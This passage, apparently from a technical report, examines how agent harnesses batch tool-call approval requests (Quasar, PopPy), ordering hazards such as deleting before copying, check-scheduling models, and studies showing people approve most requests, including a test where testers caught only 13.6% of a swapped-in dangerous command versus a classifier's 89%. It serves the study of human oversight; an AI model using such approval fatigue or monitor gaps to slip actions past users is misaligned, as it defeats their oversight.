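send_email(to="Ana", subject="Agenda: Budget",
           body=agenda_1)
send_email(to="Ben", subject="Agenda: Budget",
           body=agenda_1)
send_email(to="Carla", subject="Agenda: Budget",
           body=agenda_1)
send_email(to="Dev", subject="Agenda: Budget",
           body=agenda_1)
```

The other two meetings have the same form, with `agenda_2` and `agenda_3`. The harness already has the recipients and subjects of all twelve emails and lacks only the text. The three `read_file` calls have complete arguments, so they make up the second request. Once their results replace the three agenda variables, all twelve emails can be dispatched together.

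| Round | Calls in the request | What they were waiting for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 calendar lookup | Nothing |
| 2 | 3 file reads | The file names in the calendar |
| 3 | 12 emails | The text of the agendas |

The user answers three requests instead of 16. With ten meetings of eight attendees each, the user would still answer three requests, instead of 91, although the last would contain 80 emails.

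If reads run without approval, the outer loop needs a small change. In each round, the harness first starts any dispatchable calls that need no permission and rewrites the program with their results. It asks the user only when every dispatchable call needs approval. The calendar lookup and the three reads then run without approval, and the user gets one request with the twelve emails, compared with 12 requests from filtering alone and 3 from batching alone.

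### How many requests a program needs

The number of requests depends on how the calls depend on one another. Say that call *d* needs call *c* if the result of *c* helps determine either the arguments of *d* or whether *d* happens at all. Give each call a level:

- level(*d*) = 1 if *d* needs no other call
- level(*d*) = 1 + the highest level among the calls that *d* needs, otherwise

If every call needs approval, a call at level *k* appears in the *k*th request. Internal code alone can work out the arguments of every level-1 call, so all of these calls are in the first request. If all calls up to level *k* have run by the end of round *k*, a call at level *k* + 1 is dispatchable in time for the next request, because it needs results only from those calls. It could not have appeared earlier, because it needs at least one result from level *k*.

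The number of requests therefore equals the highest level in the program, which is the length of the longest chain of calls where each call needs the previous one's result. In the meeting program, the longest chain is the calendar lookup, a file read and an email. Adding meetings or attendees makes the batches bigger but does not lengthen the chain.

When some calls run without approval, the number of requests is the largest number of calls that need approval on any one chain. For the meeting program, that number is one if reads run without approval.

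A system that asks only about calls whose arguments are complete needs at least one request for each call on the longest chain, because those calls become complete one at a time. To ask less often, it has to get permission for something less specific than a call, such as a plan, a document or a kind of action. The rule also explains why Quasar's measured savings vary so much between tasks, since a program whose calls all lie on one chain has no calls to batch.

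### Emails that wait for one another

A small change to the program can undo most of the benefit. Suppose that `send_email` returns `True` if the message went out, and that the model writes the program to stop sending after a failure:

```python
meetings = list_meetings(day="tomorrow")
ok = True
for meeting in meetings:
    agenda = read_file(meeting["agenda_file"])
    subject = "Agenda: " + meeting["title"]
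    for person in meeting["attendees"]:
        if ok:
            ok = send_email(to=person,
                            subject=subject,
                            body=agenda)
```

The first two rounds are the same as before. After them, the emails look like this:

```python
ok_1 = send_email(to="Ana", ...)
ok_2 = send_email(to="Ben", ...) if ok_1 else ok_1
ok_3 = send_email(to="Carla", ...) if ok_2 else ok_2
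```

Only the email to Ana is dispatchable. The interpreter cannot resolve the condition on Ben's email until it has `ok_1`, the result of Ana's. The longest chain now contains the calendar lookup, one read and all twelve emails, so the user gets 1 + 1 + 12 = 14 requests if every email succeeds. If the lookup and the read don't need approval, the user gets 12, as in Python.

The way the program is written also affects which calls can be batched. Many programmers would leave out the variable `ok` and write `if not send_email(...): return`. In that version, the program starts on the second meeting only after all the emails for the first have succeeded, so even the second agenda has to wait. Each of the 16 calls then depends on the one before it, and none can be batched.

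If the user only wants to know about failures, the model can send all the emails and report the failed ones at the end, which brings the number of approval requests back to three. But the model may not do this. Mell, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Fast, Reliable, and Secure Programming Language for LLM Agents*, the first version of the Quasar paper, that models may write code as if it will run in sequence, and so may not favour a program with independent calls. A developer can ask for independent calls in the model's instructions. Sometimes, though, a program should stop at the first failure, for example when it moves money, and then the extra requests are necessary.

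A harness could also request approval for conditional calls in advance. In this example, it has the full text of all twelve emails after the second round, so it could request permission to send each one if the previous one succeeds. Quasar's approval loop does not do this, because it cannot dispatch a call inside a condition until the condition is resolved. Quasar has a mode that follows both branches of a condition, but Mell and colleagues built it to measure the uncertainty of results from other AI models.

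### Translating Python

Language models are trained on a great deal of Python but no Quasar. When Mell and colleagues tested a model on questions about images in 2025, only 28% of the programs it wrote directly in Quasar ran without error. The model therefore writes Python, and a compiler translates it into Quasar.

The main difficulty is that Python programs change their variables and Quasar programs can't. In a straight run of statements, the compiler gives each new value its own name, such as `ok_1` and `ok_2`. Inside a condition or a loop, a change may or may not happen, so the compiler turns the changed variable into a value that the block returns. Written in Python's notation, the inner loop above becomes:

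```python
def body(ok_before, person):
    def then_case():
        return send_email(to=person,
                          subject=subject,
                          body=agenda)
    def else_case():
        return ok_before
    return then_case() if ok_before else else_case()

ok_after = fold(attendees, ok_start, body)
```

If the condition is true, `ok` takes the result of the email as its new value; otherwise it keeps its old value. The fold passes this value from each attendee to the next, which makes the dependency between the emails explicit. In the original meeting program, the loops carry no changing value from one email to the next, so no such dependency appears.

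The compiler comes from PopPy (Mell, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a system for speeding up Python programs that call AI models. PopPy accepts `if`, `for`, `while`, functions, and early exits from loops with `break`, `continue` and `return`. When an `if` statement contains no early exit, the code after it does not have to wait for it. For instance, if a program books a room only when the room is free and then emails an agenda either way, the email can join the same batch as the check on whether the room is free.

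The main omission is Python's `try` and `except`, so a PopPy program can raise an error but can't catch it and continue. If any call might jump to an error handler, the interpreter can't safely run the code after that call until the call finishes, and batching depends on running that code early. A tool can instead return a value indicating failure, as `send_email` does above. Quasar also leaves out classes and inheritance, which short programs for a single task rarely use. Programs can still use ordinary Python libraries, but each use counts as an external call.

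Batching also changes what happens when an error ends the whole program. If a Python program sends twelve emails one at a time and the third raises an error, the last nine never go out. A batch starts all twelve at once, so those nine may already be on their way.

These restrictions cost little accuracy. Mell and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep to the permitted subset and compared its programs with unrestricted Python:

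| | Image questions | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ran without error, Python | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| Ran without error, subset | 97.9% | 82.8% |
| Correct answer, Python | 71.8% | 64.5% |
| Correct answer, subset | 71.4% | 63.4% |

Sending the compiler's error messages back to the model raised the share of programs that ran to 99.5% and 89.2%. The compiler finds these errors before the program starts, so a rejected program has not sent or deleted anything. Python, by contrast, often reports an error only after earlier calls have taken effect.

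Rewriting is much slower than ordinary execution, but this hardly matters. In five programs that Mell and colleagues tested with PopPy, internal code ran about 70 times slower on average than in Python, but took at most about 2.3 seconds per program. The programs still finished 3.9 times faster overall, because they spend nearly all their time waiting for external calls and PopPy lets those calls overlap. The overhead matters even less in a harness that waits for a person.

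### Why recording a run is not enough

A simpler approach would be to keep Python and use *tracing*, in which a tool runs the program with placeholders instead of real values and records each operation. For a program without conditions or loops, the record lists every call and the results it needs, so a harness could use the record to group calls into batches.

Tracing fails when the program's next step depends on a value it doesn't have yet. To execute `if ok:`, Python must choose a branch, but a placeholder is neither true nor false. Python also can't run `for meeting in meetings:` as usual when the number of meetings is unknown. PyTorch, a machine-learning library that uses tracing to speed up programs, stops recording at a branch that depends on data, and its documentation describes this limit as fundamental.

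One workaround is to trace the program with an example value. Fan (2025), in *PyTorch Graphs Three Ways*, tried this on a function that PyTorch's `torch.fx` tool could not trace because of an `if`. Given an example input, the tool recorded only the branch selected by that input. It also warned that it could not check whether later inputs would match the example.

A harness that traces only one branch of a program can miss calls that need the user's approval. Suppose a program deletes a file if its backup succeeds and emails an administrator if the backup fails. A harness that traced the program as if the backup had succeeded would show the user the deletion but not the email. If the backup then failed, the program would need to send an email the user had not been asked about, and the deletion they had been shown would not run. Quasar avoids this because the program its interpreter rewrites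 includes the conditions and loops. It keeps both branches until it has the real result, then asks the user about only the calls in the branch that applies.

### Calls that affect each other without sharing data

Quasar finds dependencies by following data, but calls can also depend on each other through the outside world:

```python
copy_file("report.doc", "backup/report.doc")
delete_file("report.doc")
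```

Suppose a program makes one call to copy a report and another to delete the original. Neither call uses the other's result, and both have complete arguments from the start, so the approval loop puts them in one batch and starts them together. If the deletion finishes first, the copy fails and the report is lost.

The user could not have prevented this by reading more carefully, because copying a report and deleting the original are both reasonable and both are in the program. The harm comes from the order, which the harness set after the user had approved the calls. Order also matters when a program transfers money into an account and then makes a payment from it, or edits a shared document and then emails it.

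Confluence doesn't protect against this, because the proof assumes that a call's behaviour depends only on its arguments. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that different rewriting sequences can produce the same effects in a different order. In Haxl, Marlow and colleagues dealt with the problem by mostly limiting programs to reading, where the order of calls makes little difference. For writes, one safe method they suggest is to have the program return a list of writes to be carried out afterwards. This method suits the meeting program, which sends all its emails at the end, but not a program that has to read back something it wrote.

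Opal turns the hidden dependency into a visible one. Each call takes an extra argument, a *handle*, and returns a new handle for the next call:

```python
files = copy_file(files, "report.doc",
                  "backup/report.doc")
files = delete_file(files, "report.doc")
```

The deletion now needs a result from the copy, so it has to wait. Calls that use different handles can still run in any order. A program can also split a handle in two, run two groups of calls side by side, and join the handles when both groups have finished. But someone has to add the handles. If a tool that needs one lacks it, Opal treats its calls as independent, so they can again run in the wrong order without any warning.

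PopPy starts from the opposite assumption. Its compiler links all external calls in their original order, and a label on each function says how far a call may depart from that order:

| Label | What a call waits for, besides its arguments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `@sequential` | All earlier sequential and read-only calls | Delete a file |
| `@readonly` | All earlier sequential calls | Read a file |
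| `@unordered` | Nothing | Ask a language model a question |

Mell and colleagues treat a function with no label as sequential, so a missing label makes a program slower but does not change what it does. But a wrong label can do harm. For example, marking `delete_file` as unordered would let the deletion run before the copy. A person should check any of these labels that a model assigns, as with effect labels.

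The safe default can add many approval requests. Suppose the developer labels the two reading tools in the meeting program `@readonly` but forgets `send_email`. Each email then waits for the one before it, and the second agenda waits for the first four emails, because an unlabelled call might have changed the file. If every call needs approval and the harness asks about a call only when it could run, this one missing label brings back all 16 requests.

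Programs can also create needless dependencies. PopPy treats a change to an ordinary Python list as sequential, because other parts of the program might be using the same list. Appending the result of each email to a list can therefore delay a later, unrelated file read. Using tuples, which are like lists but can't be changed, avoids this.

### Asking early and running in order

Much of this burden comes from waiting until a call is ready to run before asking for permission. The user can judge a call as soon as its arguments are complete, even if other calls must run first. In the backup example, the harness can show the copy and the deletion in one request and, after approval, run the copy before the deletion.

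Quasar's approval loop does not make this distinction, since it starts every call in a batch at once. Opal's handles do not help either, because a missing handle looks like any other missing argument, so the deletion has to wait for a second request. PopPy comes closer. It keeps a call in a queue from when the interpreter finds it until its turn comes, and a harness could ask the user about queued calls whose ordinary arguments are complete. This would be an extension, since PopPy does not ask users for permission.

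For the meeting program with free reads, the number of requests would be:

| Order required for emails | Ask when a call can run | Ask when its arguments are complete |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| In sequence with other emails | 12 | 1 |
| In sequence with all other calls | 12 | 3 |

The last row shows 3 because the program cannot read the second agenda until it has sent the first meeting's emails, so the harness can ask about only one meeting at a time. More precise labels would remove that wait. For example, a label could mean that emails must stay in order relative to each other but do not affect files. PopPy has only three labels, though Mell and colleagues say developers could add more precise ones.

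Asking for approval early is safe only if a failed call stops the calls that depend on it. If `copy_file` raises an error, PopPy ends the program, and the deletion, which was waiting for the copy, never runs. If `copy_file` returns `False`, the copy counts as finished and the deletion goes ahead. To prevent this, the model has to write `if copied:` before the deletion, which puts the two calls on one chain and, in Quasar, requires a second request.

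## How many interruptions batching removes, and when to ask

Batching cuts the meeting program's approval requests from 16 to three because most of the program's calls don't depend on one another. Other programs may have fewer independent calls, or far more. Mell and colleagues measured the saving on programs that GPT-5 wrote for three benchmarks. GQA consists of questions about everyday photographs. AgentDojo is the benchmark that Kolluri and colleagues used to test Prudentia. BrowseComp-Plus contains hard research questions that an agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents.

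For each task, the researchers compared a Python program with a Quasar version that made the same external calls. The Python program needs one approval request per call, while the Quasar program needs one per batch. If the Quasar program needs *r* requests for *n* calls, batching removes a fraction 1 − *r*/*n* of the requests.

| | GQA | AgentDojo | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in requests, all tasks | 26% | 26% | 97% |
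| Tasks with calls to batch | 50% | 57% | All 80 |
| Fall in requests on those tasks | 53% | 44% | 97% |
| Calls per request on those tasks | 2.1 | 1.8 | 33 |

The last row follows from the row above it. When requests fall by 53%, 47 requests replace 100, so each covers about 2.1 calls.

Savings vary widely between tasks on GQA and AgentDojo, which the averages don't show. Half the GQA tasks have no saving and the other half average 53%, so the standard deviation across all tasks must be at least 26 percentage points. For AgentDojo it must be at least 21. On BrowseComp-Plus it is only 1 point. The table therefore lists all 80 BrowseComp-Plus tasks as having calls to batch, because a single task without any would have raised the standard deviation to about 11.

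The first version of the paper, from 2025, reported similar results for 1,000 GQA tasks. Requests fell by 22% on average, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Batching was possible in 42% of the tasks, and in those, requests fell by 52% on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points.

One of the paper's examples shows why the savings on GQA vary so much. To find out whether a photograph contains an alcoholic drink, the program calls an object detector to find all the drinks, then sends each one to another model with the question "Does this have alcohol?" If the detector finds one drink, the program makes two calls in two requests, so batching saves nothing. With two drinks it makes three calls in two requests, a saving of 33%, and with four drinks it makes five calls in two requests, a saving of 60%. The longest chain has two calls in every case, so the saving depends only on how many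 drinks the detector finds.

Against these savings stands the small cost of keeping GPT-5 to Quasar's subset of Python, about one percentage point of accuracy at most.

### Thirty-three calls in one request

Cutting approval requests by 97% may not end approval fatigue, because the user still has just as many calls to read. Each remaining request covers about 33 calls on average (1/0.03). Varying the reduction by one standard deviation either way gives a range of 25 to 50.

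Some requests will be longer still, because a program's calls rarely divide evenly between its rounds. With ten meetings, the meeting program averages 30 calls per request, but the last request contains 80 of its 91 calls.

In Yan's study, people who judged every action took about eight seconds on each. At that pace, a request with 33 calls would take more than four minutes to review, and one with 80 would take almost eleven. A person may well go through a list of similar calls faster, either because the calls are easier to compare side by side or because the person has stopped reading them.

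### What the counts leave out

Mell and colleagues counted every external call as needing approval. On GQA, these calls query object detectors and other AI models without changing anything. BrowseComp-Plus programs search for and read documents. A harness that lets harmless reads run without approval would ask about few or none of these calls, in either Python or Quasar. The largest saving in the table therefore comes from tasks where a simple filter would remove most requests anyway. Approval could still make sense if the calls cost money or sent private data to another company.

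AgentDojo is closer to the situation approval is meant for, since its tasks include payments and messages, but most of them have few consequential calls. With GPT-5, the basic agent in the Prudentia tests averaged less than one such call per completed task, and a batch needs at least two. If reads don't need approval, batching probably saves much less than 26% on AgentDojo. None of the three benchmarks tests the case where batching should help most, a program with many independent calls that each deserve a person's attention, like the twelve emails.

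The comparison also leaves out programs that failed. About one in six of GPT-5's AgentDojo programs in the permitted subset failed, or one in nine after compiler feedback. A program that crashes halfway may already have asked the user for approval, and its replacement may ask again. The figures don't include those requests.

A batch also can't extend beyond one program. Many agents write a program, look at the result and then write another. If a task takes three programs whose longest chains have two, three and one calls, the user gets six requests, however many calls each program makes. Batching would also remove fewer interruptions if some calls had to run in a fixed order and the harness asked about each one only when that call could run.

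Mell and colleagues counted how many requests there would be if the user approved everything, and no person answered any of them. Both versions of a program ask about the same calls, so they can differ in safety only through the catch rate, which a count of requests can't measure. If users approved every batch of 33 without reading it, batching would still reduce the number of requests by 97%.

### Waiting for more calls

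Quasar waits for every running call to finish before it asks the user, in case the results make more calls ready to include in the same request.

Suppose reads need no approval, and two of the three agendas arrive within a second while the third takes a minute to come from a slow server. A harness that asks immediately sends one request for eight emails and another for the remaining four a minute later. Quasar's method sends one request for all twelve, but delays the first eight emails by a minute.

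Waiting to ask also means users find mistakes later. If the program looked up the wrong day's meetings, the user would notice as soon as the first emails appeared in a request. Asking early would save only one slow file read in this example, but it could save most of an hour's work in a job that spends an hour gathering data after its first email is ready.

Many agents don't need to respond immediately. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of agents in commercial use, found that 66% could take minutes or longer to respond and that 17% had no explicit time limit. In 15 of its 20 detailed case studies, the agent could work in the background, and some processed requests hourly or overnight. Voice agents were an exception, since they have to keep up with a conversation. But the survey measured how long people would wait for an agent, and a user who is willing to wait overnight for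 a report may still be unhappy if the agent stopped at midnight to ask a question.

A harness can limit the delay by setting a maximum wait. For example, it could ask once the program is stuck or any call has waited two minutes, whichever comes first. In the meeting example, the user would still get one request. If the slow server took ten minutes, the harness would ask about the first eight emails after two minutes and the other four later.

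Users often take longer to answer a request than the calls take to run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares three ways to handle a request that nobody answers. The harness can refuse the calls after a time limit, which lets the agent continue but makes the decision for the user. It can wait indefinitely, as four of the five harnesses in the paper's tests do. Or it can wait indefinitely and send one reminder, so the user at least knows the agent is stuck.

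*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, lets the agent work on other tasks while a request is pending. The agent gets a reference number for the request and a notification when the answer arrives. This combines well with batching across several tasks, but it helps little within a single Quasar program, because Quasar runs everything that doesn't depend on the answer before it asks for approval.

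### A model for scheduling checks

Engineers have long weighed the labour of inspecting a machine often against the damage that faults can do between inspections. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI agents. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each, including booking a trip and editing an image. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check the agent's work.

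When something went wrong, people usually went through four stages:

1. **Confirmation:** the user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** if it is wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correction:** the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Users spend more time confirming when checks are frequent, but an error takes longer to fix when checks are rare, because the user has more steps to search and the agent has more to redo. Zhou and colleagues use a scheduling model to find the set of checks that minimises the total expected time.

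Consider a task with *N* steps, where step *m* succeeds with probability *pₘ* if everything before it was correct. After one error, all later steps count as wrong until the agent redoes them. Suppose the user has verified the first *i* steps and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish is:

T[*i*, *j*] = *cⱼ* + P(*i*, *j*) · V(*j*) + Σ Q(*i*, *m*) · [D(*i*, *m*) + *fₘ* + R(*m*, *j*) + V(*m* − 1)]

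The sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j* that could be the first to fail. The terms are:

- *cⱼ* is the time to check the result after step *j*.
- P(*i*, *j*) = *pᵢ₊₁* × … × *pⱼ* is the chance that all the steps since the last check succeeded.
- Q(*i*, *m*) = P(*i*, *m* − 1) · (1 − *pₘ*) is the chance that step *m* was the first to fail.
- D(*i*, *m*) is the time to inspect steps *i* + 1 to *m* one by one.
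- *fₘ* is the time to explain the correction.
- R(*m*, *j*) is the time to redo steps *m* to *j*.
- V(*i*) is the smallest T[*i*, *j*] over all possible next checks, with V(*N*) = 0.

If the check finds no error, the user is at step *j* and has V(*j*) left. If step *m* failed, the user spends time on diagnosis, correction and redoing, and the verified part of the task ends at step *m* − 1. The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to do each step the first time, which is the same for every schedule.

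### Five steps

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps that succeed with probabilities 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Checking a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The example ignores correction time, which doesn't affect the best schedule because the user has to correct every error no matter when they find it.

The calculation starts at the end. If the user has verified four steps, only the final check remains. It takes one unit, and there is a 15% chance that the user then spends one unit on diagnosis, the agent spends one on redoing the step, and the user has to check again:

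V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53

With three steps verified, the user could check after step 4 and again after step 5, which takes 3.06 units on average. Checking only after step 5 takes 2.39, so it's better to wait. Continuing backwards gives the full schedule:

| Steps verified so far | Best next check | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
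| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks after steps 2 and 5. The first check comes after the two least reliable steps, before the agent runs three more that build on them. The expected total is 7.5 units, compared with 9.0 for checking every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

The best schedule depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the scheduling model put a check after almost every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it kept only the final check. The best gap between checks is also wider when each check takes longer, or when diagnosing errors and redoing work are faster.

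If all steps are equally reliable, a formula can replace the table. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that checks its work every *k* steps and, if it finds an error, repeats everything since the last check. Let ε be the chance that a step fails and *c* the cost of a check, measured in steps. The best gap is:

*k** = ½ (√(*c*² + 4*c*/β) − *c*), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

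When errors are rare and checks take little work, this is close to √(*c*/ε). Zhao and colleagues tested it on 16-step arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got 4.9% of steps wrong. An automatic check took 0.874 times as much work as a step, so the exact formula gives a gap of 3.8 steps. Of the policies that met their reliability target, checking every four steps took the least work, and the amount measured matched the prediction. A check by a person takes more work. If it took as much as 20 steps, the best gap at the same error rate would be about 12 steps.

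### Testing the schedule on people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played Overcooked, a cooking video game. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end.

The scheduled checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for Overcooked. People spent more time on checks in total but less on each one, because each one covered fewer steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the scheduled checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference.

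The scheduled checks helped mostly when the agent made its mistake near the start, cutting the time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late errors.

The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every trial in the timing comparison contained an error. When a task has no errors, extra checks can only add time. The simulated agent got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, so it should have completed about a third of the tasks without a mistake. The researchers based these rates on their preparatory runs with agents, and more reliable agents would need fewer checks.

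Exactly where the checks go may also matter less than how many there are. In simulations with the same settings, the schedule was only slightly faster than the best random-placement policy, which used the same number of checks. A harness with a rough estimate of its agent's error rate could therefore get most of the benefit by spacing checks evenly.

The scheduling model also assumes that a user who checks a result will always notice an error, but in the earlier study with eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Sessions in the larger study lasted only about 15 minutes, so they show little about how well users stay attentive over a working day.

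### Checks after the fact and permission beforehand

These results apply to work that the agent has already done. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, distinguishes *pre-execution approval*, where the agent stops before a consequential action, from *post-execution review*, where it acts first and a person inspects the result. Zhou and colleagues schedule post-execution reviews, but a request to approve a tool call has to come before the call.

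The difference matters when the agent can't redo a step. An agent can search again if it picks the wrong hotel, but it can't take back private notes it has emailed to the whole company. In the scheduling model, such a step would have an infinite redo time, so every schedule would have an infinite expected cost. Even checking after every step wouldn't help, because the check would come too late. The agent has to check before the step, and the model doesn't include checks of that kind.

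Zhou and colleagues recognise that some mistakes do more than waste time, such as emailing the wrong person or permanently deleting a file. They suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. In their simulation, the schedule at 99% reliability leaves one check at the end. That is sensible for editing an image, but an agent that sends 100 emails would send one wrong email on average, and the user would find out only after it had gone.

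In the scheduling model, one mistake spoils every later step, but calls in the same Quasar batch don't use each other's results. If one of twelve emails has the wrong address, the other eleven are unaffected. If all twelve depend on an earlier mistake, such as looking up the wrong day, they will all be wrong, but the user can see that before any are sent.

A harness can use both methods in one job. Suppose an agent edits 40 files under version control and then publishes the result to customers. The user can undo the edits, so the harness can space its checks on them according to the agent's error rate and the time each check takes. But it asks for permission right before publishing, however well the edits have gone.

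## How people respond to approval requests, single and grouped

Asking for permission right before an agent publishes something protects customers only if the user reads the request and would refuse a bad one. Several 2026 studies measured how people answer such requests, mostly for one action at a time.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest test is an experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered Claude Code's approval requests as they came up. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded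 the tester's answer. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving the request did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
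| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. If a harness sends the user the calls that a model reviewer has let through, the user's catch rate on those calls will therefore probably be lower than usual. In this experiment, adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943.

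Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it chose when to make the swap. If the people who reached 50 requests were mainly those who clicked fastest, fatigue would explain less of the fall.

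The testers had no code of their own to lose, so a developer working on a real project might be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated also have a reason to be more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, and someone who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that came out ahead.

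Even so, the measured catch rate for people reading shell commands was 13.6%, and the bias would have to be very large for the true rate to be good. Other kinds of request may be easier to judge. In Yan's study of everyday errands, people who judged every action refused about 60% of the overreaching ones.

The testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many requests. If fatigue caused all of the later decline in their catch rate, removing it would raise the average only from 13.6% to about 17%. To do much better, a harness has to send fewer requests and also make each one easier to judge.

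### Why users reject plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests in ordinary use. Attentive users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Other figures from Anthropic show more directly that users want fewer requests. About 62% of users have turned permission requests off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests turned off.

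Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single requests. A plan resembles a batch in that one answer covers several actions, so the higher rate might be evidence that people pay more attention to requests that cover more actions.

But people may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as when it uses the wrong software library or does more than they wanted. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in to stop a risky or destructive command. If users reject plans for similar reasons, most of the 39% is about the quality of the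 work.

An experiment with an older model suggests that people can change plans often and still miss the flaws in them. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 participants supervised an assistant on six simulated tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking a repair. Three of the plans had flaws. About half the participants could see the plans but not edit them. In this group, between 79% and 97%, depending on the task, said they trusted a flawed plan to give a correct outcome, and on average about one in eight distrusted it.

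The other half could edit the plans, and 104 of those 121 people changed at least one. Their edits improved one flawed plan slightly but made all three correct plans worse on average. For instance, the average quality of a correct plan for setting alarms fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. The rate of changes or rejections is therefore a poor measure of how often people catch flaws. The flaws were ordinary errors, though, and people might respond differently to a plan that would delete their files.

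Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, tested four forms of supervision with 48 people in a live web environment. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but those strategies did not improve people's success at stopping such actions as much once they were visible. A plan can steer the agent away from problematic actions before it chooses them, whereas a batch of finished calls reaches the user after the agent has chosen, when the user can only approve or refuse them.

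The 39% figure shows that users will object to a request that covers several actions, but not whether they would notice one wrong address among twelve emails.

### What developers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues also asked their 203 developers how carefully they check an agent's code and its actions. About half, 105 of the 202 who answered, said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Of this group, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the less careful code reviewers. This difference could easily be due to chance.

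The survey covered seven types of action. For requests to read passwords or other sensitive files, 21% of developers often approved without close review, the lowest share for any type. The highest share was 36%, for access to the internet or connected services, through which private data can leave the system.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the approval habits came first, but it gives little reason to expect warnings about prompt injection to fix careless approval.

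These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be sensible. The researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening for careless and automated answers.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, give more detail about what happens at the moment of approval. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions:

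| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Look harder at writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

The interviews suggest why attention falls. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, then found that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another said that careful reading was exhausting. A third complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent. One person also described approving requests without much thought when in a rush.

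Some of these complaints are about interruptions, which batching reduces. Others are about how many calls there are and how alike they are, and reviewing 80 similar emails in a batch is no less monotonous than reviewing them one at a time. But people say they look harder at anything unexpected, and an odd call may stand out more next to eleven ordinary ones. Because 22.4% of respondents refuse blanket permissions and prefer the agent to ask each time, a harness that groups calls should probably let users turn grouping off.

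People's confidence is a poor guide to how well they review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work contained planted defects. The participants ran tests and inspected output, but often failed to produce the specific evidence that would have exposed a defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied considerably.

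### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared how many harmful tool calls people refuse when they review the same calls singly and in batches. Existing studies each leave out part of this comparison.

*The Decision Packet* (2026) is a practitioner's account of grouping an agent's questions. The agent had checked a set of websites for broken links and fixed most of them itself, but needed decisions on fourteen. It asked about them one at a time in chat and stopped work after each question. For each answer, the author had to work out again which page was involved and what the alternatives were. The essay recommends collecting such questions into one packet. Grouping related questions plausibly saves some of this effort, but the essay offers no measurements. The agent's questions were also about which option was best, whereas approval is meant to catch actions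 that shouldn't happen at all.

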